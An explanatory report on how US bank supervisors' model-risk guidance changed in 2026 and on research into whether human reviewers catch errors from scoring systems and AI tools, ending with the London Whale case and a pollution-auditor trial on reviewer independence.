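The agencies also advise banks to define roles and accountability clearly, and they give "misalignment of incentives between different reporting lines", such as those for developers and validators, as an example of a conflict of interest. The example is ambiguous because SR 11-7 relied on this difference in incentives, which the agencies treat as a possible problem. A bank could respond sensibly by tying both groups' bonuses to how well the score predicts defaults two years later. It could also give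 the validators a share of the January launch bonus, which would align everyone's incentives but defeat the purpose of the review. The text doesn't distinguish between these responses.

The guidance is also less critical of the managers who use a model. SR 26-2 still describes their questions as useful, but it omits the warning in the 2011 guidance that they seldom object to errors in their own favour.

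### What the agencies dropped and kept

The new guidance is 12 pages long, compared with 21 for the old. The table lists the main differences.

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Who validates | Generally people who neither built nor use the model and have no stake in it | Experts with enough independence to stay objective |
| How often | A review of each model at least once a year | Depends on the model, how much it changes and practical limits |
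| Serious faults | No use, or only under very tight constraints, until the bank resolves them | Adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment may be warranted |
| Board and senior management | Oversee model risk | No stated role |
| Harm that counts as model risk | Financial loss, poor decisions and damage to reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
| Banks concerned | All, with simpler arrangements where models are few or unimportant | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |

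The change in how banks handle serious faults may matter most to loan applicants. If validators find that a scoring system already in use underrates nearly everyone who is self-employed, the bank considers under SR 26-2 whether to adjust or rebuild it. The bank can now also decide whether to restrict the system in the meantime.

The agencies have also widened the reasons for using a model before validation is complete. The 2011 guidance allowed for this when a bank had too little data to do the necessary checks. SR 26-2 gives the example of "an urgent business need". An outsider can verify a shortage of data, but a manager can create urgency by promising the lending department a new system by January.

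Even so, in a real emergency, such as a pandemic that suddenly changed who could repay, a new score with incomplete checks might do less harm than a validated one that relied on the previous year's economy. The bank could meanwhile warn loan officers about the new score's limitations, use it only for loans under $5,000 and compare its predictions with missed payments every week.

Much of the 2011 method remains. Validators still examine whether a model's design makes sense, compare its outputs with what later happened, and monitor it in use. Banks should still validate models they buy and consider how models interact, since two models that rely on the same faulty data can fail together. A bank that validated its models well in 2025 would have little reason to change its methods, though it would have to correct policies that cite the withdrawn documents as their authority.

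The $30 billion threshold does not exempt smaller banks, which may still find the guidance relevant if they have many complex models or do unusual business. The agencies reason that smaller banks generally have internal practices suited to their size. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that its guidance did not require them to validate models every year. Size is a reasonable measure if the concern is a bank's own losses or the damage its failure would do, but a wrong refusal harms an applicant as much at a $20 billion bank as at a $200 billion one.

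### Generative and agentic AI outside the guidance

Footnote 3 of SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which can carry out a series of actions towards a goal. There is a good reason not to apply the old methods to them unchanged. A credit score predicts defaults, and validators can wait a year and count them. A language model that summarises a loan file makes no prediction to compare with an outcome, and it may summarise the same file differently tomorrow. The American Banker column accepts this point, arguing that rigidly applying SR 11-7 to language models was creating uncertainty and slowing thoughtful deployment.

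The exclusion can, however, apply to only part of a single decision. Suppose an AI agent reads a woman's bank statements, works out her income, sends the figure to a conventional scoring model and writes her a refusal. SR 26-2 covers the scoring model but not the agent, so validators who kept to its scope would check only the scoring model. If the agent mistakes maternity pay for her normal salary, the refusal will be wrong even if the scoring model works perfectly.

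In April, the agencies promised to issue a request in "the near future" for information on banks' use of AI, but it was still only planned in June, according to Quartz (2026). Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in May that banks were relying on existing risk-management frameworks and that supervisors should assess whether their guidance was "fit for the future". Quartz also reported that JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, planned later in the year to deploy AI agents that could work for hours without human intervention.

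### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

On 4 November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for evaluating how banks use AI in ordinary business, including credit decisions, payments and fraud detection. Despite its title, the framework isn't about machines that surpass people. An executive order that autumn introduced "super intelligence" as the government's term for what federal law had called artificial intelligence, together with its "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The OCC says the framework applies more to generative and agentic systems, because SR 26-2 covers the rest.

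Its overarching principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure or misuse grow, and depend less on the system's technical sophistication. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write internal drafts. SR 26-2 probably wouldn't cover that agent even without footnote 3, because its definition of a model excludes simple fixed rules.

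The framework has sixteen components, one of which covers human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a person on the loop needs both the authority and the "practical ability" to intervene. This matters because someone watching 300 decisions a minute on a screen has the authority to stop any of them but can't do so in practice.

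The OCC suggests choosing the level of human involvement in light of several factors, including these four:

- Consequences. An agent that drafts a reply about branch opening hours needs less supervision than one that refuses loans.
- Autonomy. If an agent only recommends a refusal, a loan officer already stands between it and the applicant. If it sends the letter itself, the bank has to add a check.
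- Reversibility. A bank can withdraw a mistaken refusal the next day but may never recover a payment to a fraudster. Approval in advance is therefore more valuable for the payment.
- Operating volume. Ten loan officers who spend five minutes on each case can approve about 960 cases in an eight-hour day (10 × 480 ÷ 5). An agent that handles 20,000 would need another arrangement, such as approval of the largest loans and monitoring of the rest.

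Whether a decision is reversible depends on whose point of view the bank takes. The bank can reverse a refusal, but by then the applicant may have lost the flat she needed the deposit for.

The framework could be circular, because a bank may classify a use of AI partly by its degree of human oversight, and that classification may then help decide how much oversight and validation the use needs. A bank that has a loan officer review every refusal could place its agent in a lower risk class and validate it less. If the officer confirms almost everything without looking, both the oversight and the validation are weak. An OCC examiner could avoid this problem by first asking what would happen if the officer caught none of the agent's errors.

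Morrison Foerster reports that a bank may also adapt the independence of its model-risk work on AI, along with its scope and frequency, based on the potential consequences, how quickly the system changes, whether it gives varying answers, and how far it relies on outside suppliers. The OCC adds that uses with greater consequences may warrant "more independent validation". This fits SR 26-2's idea of sufficient independence but is more helpful, because it shows an examiner when to expect more independence. The drafting assistant could have a reviewer from the same team, while the agent that refuses loans should have one from outside the team.

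The framework also includes "Internal Audit & Independent Challenge", which the OCC places under assurance, the group of components meant to provide evidence that controls continue to work. Independent challenge therefore applies after launch as well as before it, which makes sense for a system whose supplier may update it every few weeks.

The OCC's framework doesn't bind banks, and nearly everything in it is something a bank "may" or "could" do. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework sets no supervisory expectations and that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Examiners should look at how AI adds to existing risks, such as credit or compliance risk, rather than treat it as a separate category.

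Banks will probably still read the framework closely. Morrison Foerster tells its clients that it gives insight into what examiners may consider, and a compliance officer who knows the likely questions will prepare answers. SR 11-7 was also guidance, and if RiskTemplate's account is right, examiners turned it into a checklist. The same could happen to the sixteen components, particularly with less experienced examiners. The OCC plans to update the framework regularly, which may help because a changing checklist is harder to follow mechanically.

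The framework is only for the OCC's examiners, so it covers national banks and federal savings associations. A state regulator and either the Federal Reserve or the FDIC supervise each state-chartered bank. Two banks that use the same loan agent could therefore face different questions about it from their examiners.

### Whether supervisors have lost their leverage

The American Banker column supports removing a framework that doesn't fit, but considers "removing a framework without replacing it" dangerous. It cites the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks relied on models that underestimated how many investments could fail together. The column argues that these models received too little independent challenge. SR 11-7 was meant to prevent this from happening again.

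That history doesn't show that guidance on validation is enough. The OCC had already issued guidance on validating models in May 2000, according to a footnote in the 2011 text from the Federal Reserve and the OCC, so national banks had official advice on the subject for more than seven years before the crisis. That advice may have been too narrow, or examiners may not have insisted on it. If they didn't, the critics have a stronger argument, because the new guidance gives examiners less to insist on.

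The column is more persuasive about agents. SR 11-7 was designed for individual models with a named owner and a validator. Agents often work in chains, each using the previous one's output, so a mistaken income figure can pass through a credit check, an interest-rate calculation and a letter before anyone sees it. SR 26-2 advises banks to consider how models depend on each other, but footnote 3 excludes agents from that advice. The column also cites a 2026 Deloitte report in which nearly three-quarters of companies planned to deploy autonomous agents within two years, but only 21% had a mature way of governing them. Those figures are for companies in general, and banks may be better prepared because they have managed model risk for decades.

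The OCC's November framework partly addresses this criticism. The column asks whether a bank could name the person responsible for every agent in its critical processes. The framework suggests that a bank keep a complete inventory and identify accountable executives and an owner for each use, so OCC examiners now have a basis for asking that question. But because the OCC sets no specific expectations, the bank can reply that it does things differently.

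The loss of leverage is clearest before a model has done any damage. Suppose an examiner visits a bank in March and finds that nobody competent has validated its new loan score. If RiskTemplate is right about past practice, the examiner could previously have raised a formal "matter requiring attention" for that reason alone. Under SR 26-2, the examiner has to show a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice, which is hard to do in March if the first defaults won't come until autumn.

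In *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2019), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. That act requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect. The decision suggests how much weight the old guidance carried, but the GAO was interpreting one statute and didn't decide whether banks had to obey SR 11-7. The American Banker column therefore goes too far when it infers that supervisors fully expected banks to follow the guidance, whatever its label, and that SR 26-2 repeats the pattern. The agencies also state in SR 26-2 that departing from it won't bring criticism, which a bank can quote to an insistent examiner.

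Defenders of the change reply that the underlying duty is intact. The OCC still expects banks to conduct all their activities safely, soundly and lawfully, whatever technology they use. It states in its framework that the risks AI contributes to "should be identified, measured, monitored and controlled". American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, another opinion column, also argues that banks must still deal with the risks of generative and agentic AI even though the guidance leaves them out. On this view, an examiner can still ask how a bank tests its loan agent and draw conclusions from a poor answer.

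The reach of those general powers is less certain, because the OCC has also revised how it uses them. Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement* reports that the revised policies direct examiners to focus on issues that materially affect safety, soundness and legal compliance. The OCC may take enforcement action against a large or complex bank over practices that it would treat differently at a community bank. A major bank with an untested agent that approves billions in loans would therefore have more reason to worry than a small bank that bought the same agent.

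The agencies' position would be stronger if they also inspected the reviews more closely. If the standard is rigour, someone outside the bank has to be able to recognise a poor review and object to it. An examiner could choose ten recent validations, read them closely and ask what the bank changed as a result. This would reveal more than a check of reporting lines, and SR 26-2 doesn't prevent it. But the examiner would still need a way to make the bank act on a bad result before losses appeared.

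Some errors never cause large losses for a bank. Suppose the scoring system refuses 2,000 creditworthy people a year, and the bank would have earned $300 on each loan. The bank loses $600,000, about a thousandth of one per cent of the assets of a $50 billion bank, and no examiner could call that a threat to its soundness. Fair-lending law prohibits discrimination by sex, so it may help if the people refused are mostly women returning from maternity leave, but it probably won't help if they are mostly self-employed.

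## Do human reviewers catch the system's errors?

If a scoring system refuses creditworthy self-employed people, and neither bank examiners nor fair-lending law corrects this, the applicants depend on the loan officer who checks the refusals. The rules on human oversight don't specify how many wrong scores that officer must catch, but experiments have measured how many errors people do catch, and a few public bodies have kept relevant records.

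### Green's case against human oversight policies

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasize that officials keep discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all 41 are based on the assumption that people can oversee algorithms, and that most research suggests people can't do this reliably.

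Green thinks human reviewers miss errors because the task they are given is too hard. An agency buys a prediction tool because it predicts better than the agency's staff, then asks the same staff to find its mistakes. Green says that judging someone else's prediction is harder than making one. In the studies he cites, people followed wrong predictions and overruled right ones. Explanations often made them trust the tool more, even when it was wrong, and training reduced automation bias but did not remove it.

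Green also argues that a check that doesn't work can do harm, because it makes a bad system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consider a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But there is no reason to use a score unless it is allowed to change some sentences, and then judges have to catch its errors. Green found little evidence that they can.

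In Green's other example, Detroit police arrested a man because of a face-recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators did make a mistake, but the chief's department had chosen to use the system. Green argues that an agency can take the credit when a tool works and blame the person overseeing it when it fails.

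Most of Green's evidence is older than today's language models, and he mentions one contrary study, in which child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of a screening tool's errors. So the evidence doesn't show that people can never catch a system's errors. How reliably they need to catch them depends on how often the system is wrong.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and 40 are wrong. A reviewer checks all 1,000, catches 30% of the errors and overturns 2% of the correct decisions.

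The reviewer corrects 30% of the system's 40 errors, which is 12, and leaves 28. The reviewer also wrongly changes 2% of the 960 correct decisions, or about 19. That makes about 47 errors, compared with 40 without review. The 2% rate adds more errors than the 30% rate removes because it applies to 24 times as many cases.

In general, let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of errors the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of correct outputs the reviewer wrongly overturns. Without review, the error rate is *e*. With review, it is *e*(1 − *c*) + *f*(1 − *e*). Review helps if the second figure is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

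**catch rate × error rate > false-override rate × (1 − error rate)**

In the example, review corrects 1.2% of all decisions but makes 1.92% wrong, so it increases the total number of errors. To reduce errors, the reviewer would have to catch more than 48% of the system's errors or wrongly overturn fewer than 1.25% of its correct decisions, with the other rate unchanged.

The condition gets harder to meet as the system improves. The table keeps the false-override rate at 2%.

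| Share of outputs that are wrong | Catch rate needed for review to help |
|---|---|
| 10% | More than 18% |
| 4% | More than 48% |
| 2% | More than 98% |
| 1% | Impossible |

If a bank cuts its system's error rate from 4% to 2%, a useful reviewer may therefore become harmful without working any differently.

The condition treats all errors as equally harmful, which they rarely are. The reviewer in the example adds 1.6 errors for each one corrected (19.2 ÷ 12), so review would still be worthwhile if each corrected error would have done more than 1.6 times as much harm as an added one. If the loan officer checks only refusals, each corrected error gives a loan to a creditworthy person, while each added error gives one to someone who can't repay, which costs the bank money. The bank and the applicants may well disagree about how to weigh the two kinds of error.

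Researchers therefore need to measure both the errors people catch and the correct outputs they spoil. Many studies report only the first.

### Professionals overseeing a discriminatory system

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the experiment closest to the EU rules, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues). The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers within a time limit and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. They then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, among other things, and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

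In a summer 2023 experiment, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. About a third had no AI, a third had advice from a fair model and a third had advice from a generic one. The researchers told the groups with AI what their model did, including that relying on the generic one could lead to discrimination. They paid participants according to how well an applicant they had chosen performed.

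The warning made no measurable difference, and participants followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one. They didn't follow either very closely, choosing the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time even when the gap in grades was wide. The models still affected whom they chose. Professionals without AI slightly favoured women, those with the fair model showed no such preference, and those with the generic model discriminated against women.

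Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. Most participants would have earned significantly more by following the advice every time. They overrode it partly to suit their own preferences for certain kinds of applicant. The experiment therefore supports Green by showing that a system's bias can persist even when its overseers readily disagree with it.

The payment scheme may explain some of this, since it rewarded picking strong performers but not fairness, though such an incentive is realistic. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals saw themselves as representing their employer and showed no wish to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for more guidance on when to override a recommendation.

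*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), an American study of CV screening, found that a biased tool swayed people's choices. In each round, participants had four minutes to pick three of five candidates for interview. The CVs were equally good, and names and club memberships signalled race. The 528 participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or an unbiased one. When the simulated AI preferred one group, they favoured that group up to 90% of the time.

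The choice of candidates probably explains much of the gap between 55% and 90%. When the CVs are equally good, following the tool seems harmless and no single choice looks wrong, so the bias shows only across many choices. In the European study, the applicants differed in education, income and interview scores, so participants had their own reasons to disagree with the tool.

### Experiments with planted mistakes

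Other researchers plant mistakes in the advice and count how many people notice. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises the study usually cited, by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every experience level got about 80% of gradings right. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, 25% among moderately experienced ones and 46% among very experienced ones.

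Later trials use real language models, whose fluent answers might be even more persuasive. In the 2025 trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors who had taken AI training diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice. For one group, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three of the cases. Patel, who writes a newsletter on healthcare AI, gives that group's mean accuracy as 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free advice. If the whole gap came from the three cases with errors, accuracy on those fell by about 23 points, which is serious but much less than the drop among the radiologists. Because both groups had AI, the trial can't show whether the doctors would have done better without it.

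The most detailed recent evidence is about software. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic programming skills used an AI agent to write code. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a "silent" defect, which passed the automatic checks but broke a written requirement. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

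An organisation that relies on its reviewers to report when they feel unsure would have missed most of those failures. AI advice may also discourage people from admitting doubt. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people given AI advice were much less likely to withhold judgement, even when the advice was wrong. A loan officer who would otherwise have asked for another bank statement might simply confirm the score.

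People also rely on AI too little. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' reasoning, although the model did well by itself. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) finds that people don't distinguish well enough between right and wrong advice and that, overall, they use AI advice too little. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical could therefore lead them to catch more errors but also to override more correct advice.

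AI advice can still be better than none. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* reports that, of 185 medical students, 65 became more accurate after using AI and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as influential, so students who felt it had changed their minds couldn't reliably tell whether it had helped.

### Reviewers at work

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes most research on oversight for being either conceptual or based on artificial tasks. In an experiment, a third or half of the advice may be wrong. If a real system errs in one case in 25, long runs of correct outputs can make reviewers less attentive, and reviewers also face pressure from their caseload and their manager.

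From 2014, Poland's job centres used a computer to sort unemployed people into three profiles, based on 24 pieces of information such as age, disability and interview answers. The profile determined what help people could apply for, and those in the third often got very little. Clerks could change the profile, but AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports early statistics showing that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. This was mostly because they lacked time to consider decisions in detail, but also because they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

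The profiles did need changes. Eighty percent of job centres concluded that the system should change, and 44% found profiling useless in their daily work. The national audit office found that profiling could lead to discrimination. If 4% of the profiles had been wrong, clerks who changed 1% could have corrected at most a quarter of the errors. The government decided to scrap the system after criticism and a constitutional court ruling against it.

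American judges override more often. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in court, reports a study in which judges followed a pretrial risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. Green cites evidence that judges frequently override such tools to detain people the tool would release, and that they treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. But *Man and machine* also describes a study in which some judges outperformed the algorithm, apparently by making good use of information it lacked. Average results would hide these judges' performance, and a court that banned all overrides to prevent other judges' mistakes would also lose their better decisions.

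Hurried reviewers can miss errors even when no AI is involved. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) examined debt cases in Los Angeles, where a creditor can win by default if the debtor doesn't respond. Court attorneys spend about four minutes checking each request for a default judgment against more than a dozen requirements. The court had granted all 92 requests in a random sample, although 6 had defects that should have prevented it, such as a claim filed too late.

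The researchers then built an assistant on the language model GPT-4.1 and tested it with 66 law students, who had up to ten minutes per case. Students with the assistant judged requirements 6% more accurately and 26% faster, on average, than students without it. The assisted students relied on some of its wrong recommendations but caught most of them. This is the best result for human reviewers among the recent studies, partly because each recommendation came with the supporting passage from the court file, so students could check it quickly.

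Worledge and colleagues also report both kinds of error. Of 204 reviews, 11 concerned cases with a defect that should have stopped the judgment. Unaided students rejected 73% of these (about 8) but also rejected 18% of the sound cases (about 35). If both kinds of error count equally, the court's habit of granting everything would have produced fewer errors. With the assistant, students caught about 9 defects and rejected about 17 sound cases.

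Wrongful judgments should count for more than wrongful rejections, because a wrongful judgment can lead to deductions from someone's wages, whereas a company whose sound claim is rejected can presumably object or try again. Unaided review was worthwhile if a wrongful judgment is more than about four times as bad as a wrongful rejection. With the assistant, that threshold fell to about two times.

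### Can better conditions raise the catch rate?

Defenders of human oversight reply that Green's evidence shows what happens when reviewers are badly prepared, rushed and given poor tools, and that the remedy is to improve those conditions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a multidisciplinary framework, similarly makes effective oversight depend on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them and whether the available interventions work. The evidence for the proposed improvements is uneven.

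General training about AI has helped only modestly. The doctors whom ChatGPT misled had all had it, and in the coding study, experience with AI agents made no difference. Skill at the underlying task seems to matter more. Beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience also helped the radiologists. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports that, in a simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, more senior trainees had far lower odds of automation bias, but it notes that the sample was small.

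A bank would therefore do better to assign the review to people who can assess a loan without the score than to send inexperienced staff on an AI course. Such people may become harder to find. One programmer interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* felt her skills were "getting rusty" because the AI wrote all her code.

Training aimed at a particular bias shows some promise. In the study by Wilson and colleagues, people who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status were 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype. The researchers gave the test just before the task, so the result doesn't show whether the effect would last.

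Participants in the coding study spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. They must have spent some of the extra time fixing the defect, so the figures don't prove that longer review finds more defects. The Los Angeles comparison also suggests that more time helps, because students with ten minutes caught defects that attorneys with four minutes had missed. But the students also had a checklist and knew they were in a study. None of these trials gave similar reviewers different amounts of time for the same cases, though that experiment would be easy to run.

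The evidence is strongest for better interfaces, but it doesn't support every kind of explanation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes earlier research as finding that explanations can increase over-reliance, and that they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the task alone. The court assistant's quotations make checking easy in this way. A loan officer who sees a chart showing that "income" lowered a credit score by 12 points still can't tell whether that number is right. A link to the payslip from which the system read the income would be more useful.

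Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer also helps. *Beyond AI advice* recommends going further by having the person and the AI judge each case independently, with a tiebreaker to settle disagreements. The tiebreakers were more likely to side with a correct AI than people who had received its advice directly. The drawback is that someone has to assess every case from scratch, which is the work many organisations bought the system to avoid.

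*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings attached to individual answers. The study gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and half of the advice contained serious errors. Some doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored significantly higher than doctors who saw only the advice. This is encouraging, but the doctors may partly have moved their trust from ChatGPT to the other three models, and the light would be green if all four made the same mistake.

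Spain's AI agency suggests that organisations regularly test their staff with deliberate mistakes, but none of these studies measured the effect of doing so. In the closest study, *Looks Fine to Me*, participants resolved 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their solutions had really performed. Their confidence hardly changed. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so practice may account for part of the improvement in defect resolution.

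Any extra alertness may also fade quickly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people, although the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty. If the effect is real, an employer that plants errors once a year will learn how well its recruiters catch them that day but won't keep them alert for the rest of the year.

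Incentives also affect how reviewers use the system's advice. In the experiments on saying "I don't know", people with AI advice answered correctly more often when money was at stake, but the advice still made them much less willing to withhold judgement. The Polish clerks had an incentive to leave the computer's answer unchanged. An employer could change that at little cost by asking staff to justify a sample of the scores they accepted as well as those they changed.

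### Appeal and accountability

Human review has purposes other than accuracy. *Better together*, an article defending human oversight as a means to fairness, points out that the EU Court of Justice has linked human intervention to fair decisions, including in the SCHUFA case on credit scores. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, concluded from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. Evidence that reviewers catch few errors doesn't refute these arguments, because they are about what people are owed.

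Appeals also have a statistical advantage, because people are more likely to contest a decision they think is wrong. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 people appeal, and 20 of them did receive a wrong decision. The reviewer who turned 40 errors into 47 would now correct 6 errors (30% of 20) and add about 0.6 (2% of 30), so the total would fall from 40 to about 35. The appellants may also bring documents that the system never had, which should raise the catch rate. The same reasoning favours sending a loan officer only the doubtful cases.

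Green objects that appeals come after the harm and can be slow. In the example, half of the wrongly treated people never appeal. None of these studies measured how many mistakes real appeals corrected, so that part of the defence is based more on law and principle than on measurement.

Accountability is harder to defend on the present evidence. It makes sense to hold reviewers responsible for decisions they could have changed, but a Polish clerk with no time and a disapproving supervisor was not in that position. Holding such a clerk responsible mostly protects whoever set the workload from blame.

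### Testing the reviewers before launch

Green wants to move the burden of proof to the institution. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to show in writing that the use is acceptable at all, that the algorithm is trustworthy enough for the stakes, and that the decision doesn't depend too heavily on individual discretion. He would ban some uses, such as face recognition by the police, however accurate they became. He doesn't conclude that governments should never use algorithms, or that they should let algorithms decide alone.

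If the agency plans to rely on human oversight, it would also have to show that the oversight works. Green suggests first testing ordinary people with the algorithm in a laboratory, because that is quick and cheap, and then testing the officials who will use it. The agency would keep monitoring after launch, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report before the algorithm is used. Green bases this on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology.

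The test transfers easily to a private bank, but the public vote doesn't, because a bank has no city council to ask. The Los Angeles trial is close to what Green has in mind: the researchers tried the assistant on law students, measured both kinds of error, and proposed a more realistic evaluation before the court relied on the assistant. The trial favoured the assistant, which shows that such tests don't necessarily block new systems.

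For the loan-scoring system, the bank could give its officers a mix of sound and faulty refusals and count how many of each they overturned. It would have to plant the errors itself, such as a salary with a digit missing or maternity pay entered as normal income, because old files don't show whether the people it refused would have repaid. This test would show whether officers can correct mistakes in a single file, but not whether they would notice a bias against a whole group.

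## Does separating reviewers from developers improve the review?

Whoever reviews a scoring system, not the loan officer, is responsible for finding a bias that runs through all of it. The 2011 and 2026 US guidance differ on which matters more, the reviewer's separation from the developers or the rigour of the review. There are few direct comparisons of AI reviews with and without this separation, but a trading loss at a bank, a trial of pollution auditors and a medical scandal provide evidence.

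### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts that work somewhat like insurance against borrowers defaulting. Traders in the London branch of its Chief Investment Office had built the positions, which were so large that the press called one trader the London Whale. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) describes how the office treated the models that measured its risk.

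One of these models calculated value at risk (VaR), which JPMorgan defined as the daily loss that a portfolio should exceed on only about one trading day in twenty. In January 2012, the office's trades pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit. The office was about to replace its model with one built by its own head of quantitative analytics, who had not built a VaR model before.

The bank's Model Review Group, which was separate from the office, had to approve the new model. The reviewers saw that staff ran the model by hand through a series of spreadsheets, and described this process as error-prone. They asked the office to automate the process but approved the model at the end of January, before it had done so. The office had pressed them to hurry, and the bank's internal task force later concluded that the pressure may have made them more willing to overlook the flaws. The office still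 hadn't automated the process when the bank dropped the model in May.

One spreadsheet contained a wrong formula that lowered the VaR, according to the trade magazine Treasury & Risk (2013). The modeller had meant to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the correct answer would be 9.5% (10 ÷ 105), but the spreadsheet would give 4.8% (10 ÷ 210). The error made the market look about half as volatile as it was.

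When the bank switched models, the office's reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million. The formula probably doesn't explain the whole fall, because the office had expected lower figures from the new model anyway. After returning to the old model, the bank restated the office's average VaR for the quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

An examiner who looked only at reporting lines would have found little wrong with the Model Review Group. A more competent review might have caught the formula error, since recalculating a few positions by hand would probably have exposed it. But the reviewers had already identified the spreadsheets as a weak point. They mainly lacked the influence, or the will, to make the office fix the process before using the model.

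The office also ignored warnings from other measures. It exceeded a limit on its sensitivity to credit prices by 100% in January and by more than 1,000% in mid-April, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Traders and managers called the measure faulty and pushed the bank to replace it. They might have responded the same way to a correct VaR figure.

In March, the head of quantitative analytics challenged another risk model, built by a separate research group at the bank. He called one use of it "madness", but the group defended it. He then proposed dividing the office's trades between two calculations in whichever way produced the lowest capital requirement. A member of the research group warned him by phone not to put such things in email, then discussed with him how to divide the trades. By the end of March the bank had let him design the initial split, so the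 research group kept its model but gave way on which trades it covered.

Separation still mattered in this case, because the people who built the new VaR model worked for the unit whose risk it measured and had a reason to want low figures. The Senate staff recommended that regulators investigate models that substantially lower a bank's measured risk. Mother Jones' *I Can’t Keep This Going* reports that an OCC official agreed at the Senate hearing that the new measurements should have been a "red flag".

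The later investigations allow a small comparison between insiders and outsiders. The bank's task force, led by one of its senior executives, explained the spreadsheet error in detail. But Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, pointed out that its views on the chief executive's role matched what the chief executive had already concluded. Senate staff, investigating from outside the bank, published the recorded call about keeping things out of email.

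### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The strongest evidence on reviewers' incentives comes from a two-year trial that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories in the trial had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions, and each normally chose and paid its own auditor. Under existing safeguards, auditors needed relevant degrees and certification, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

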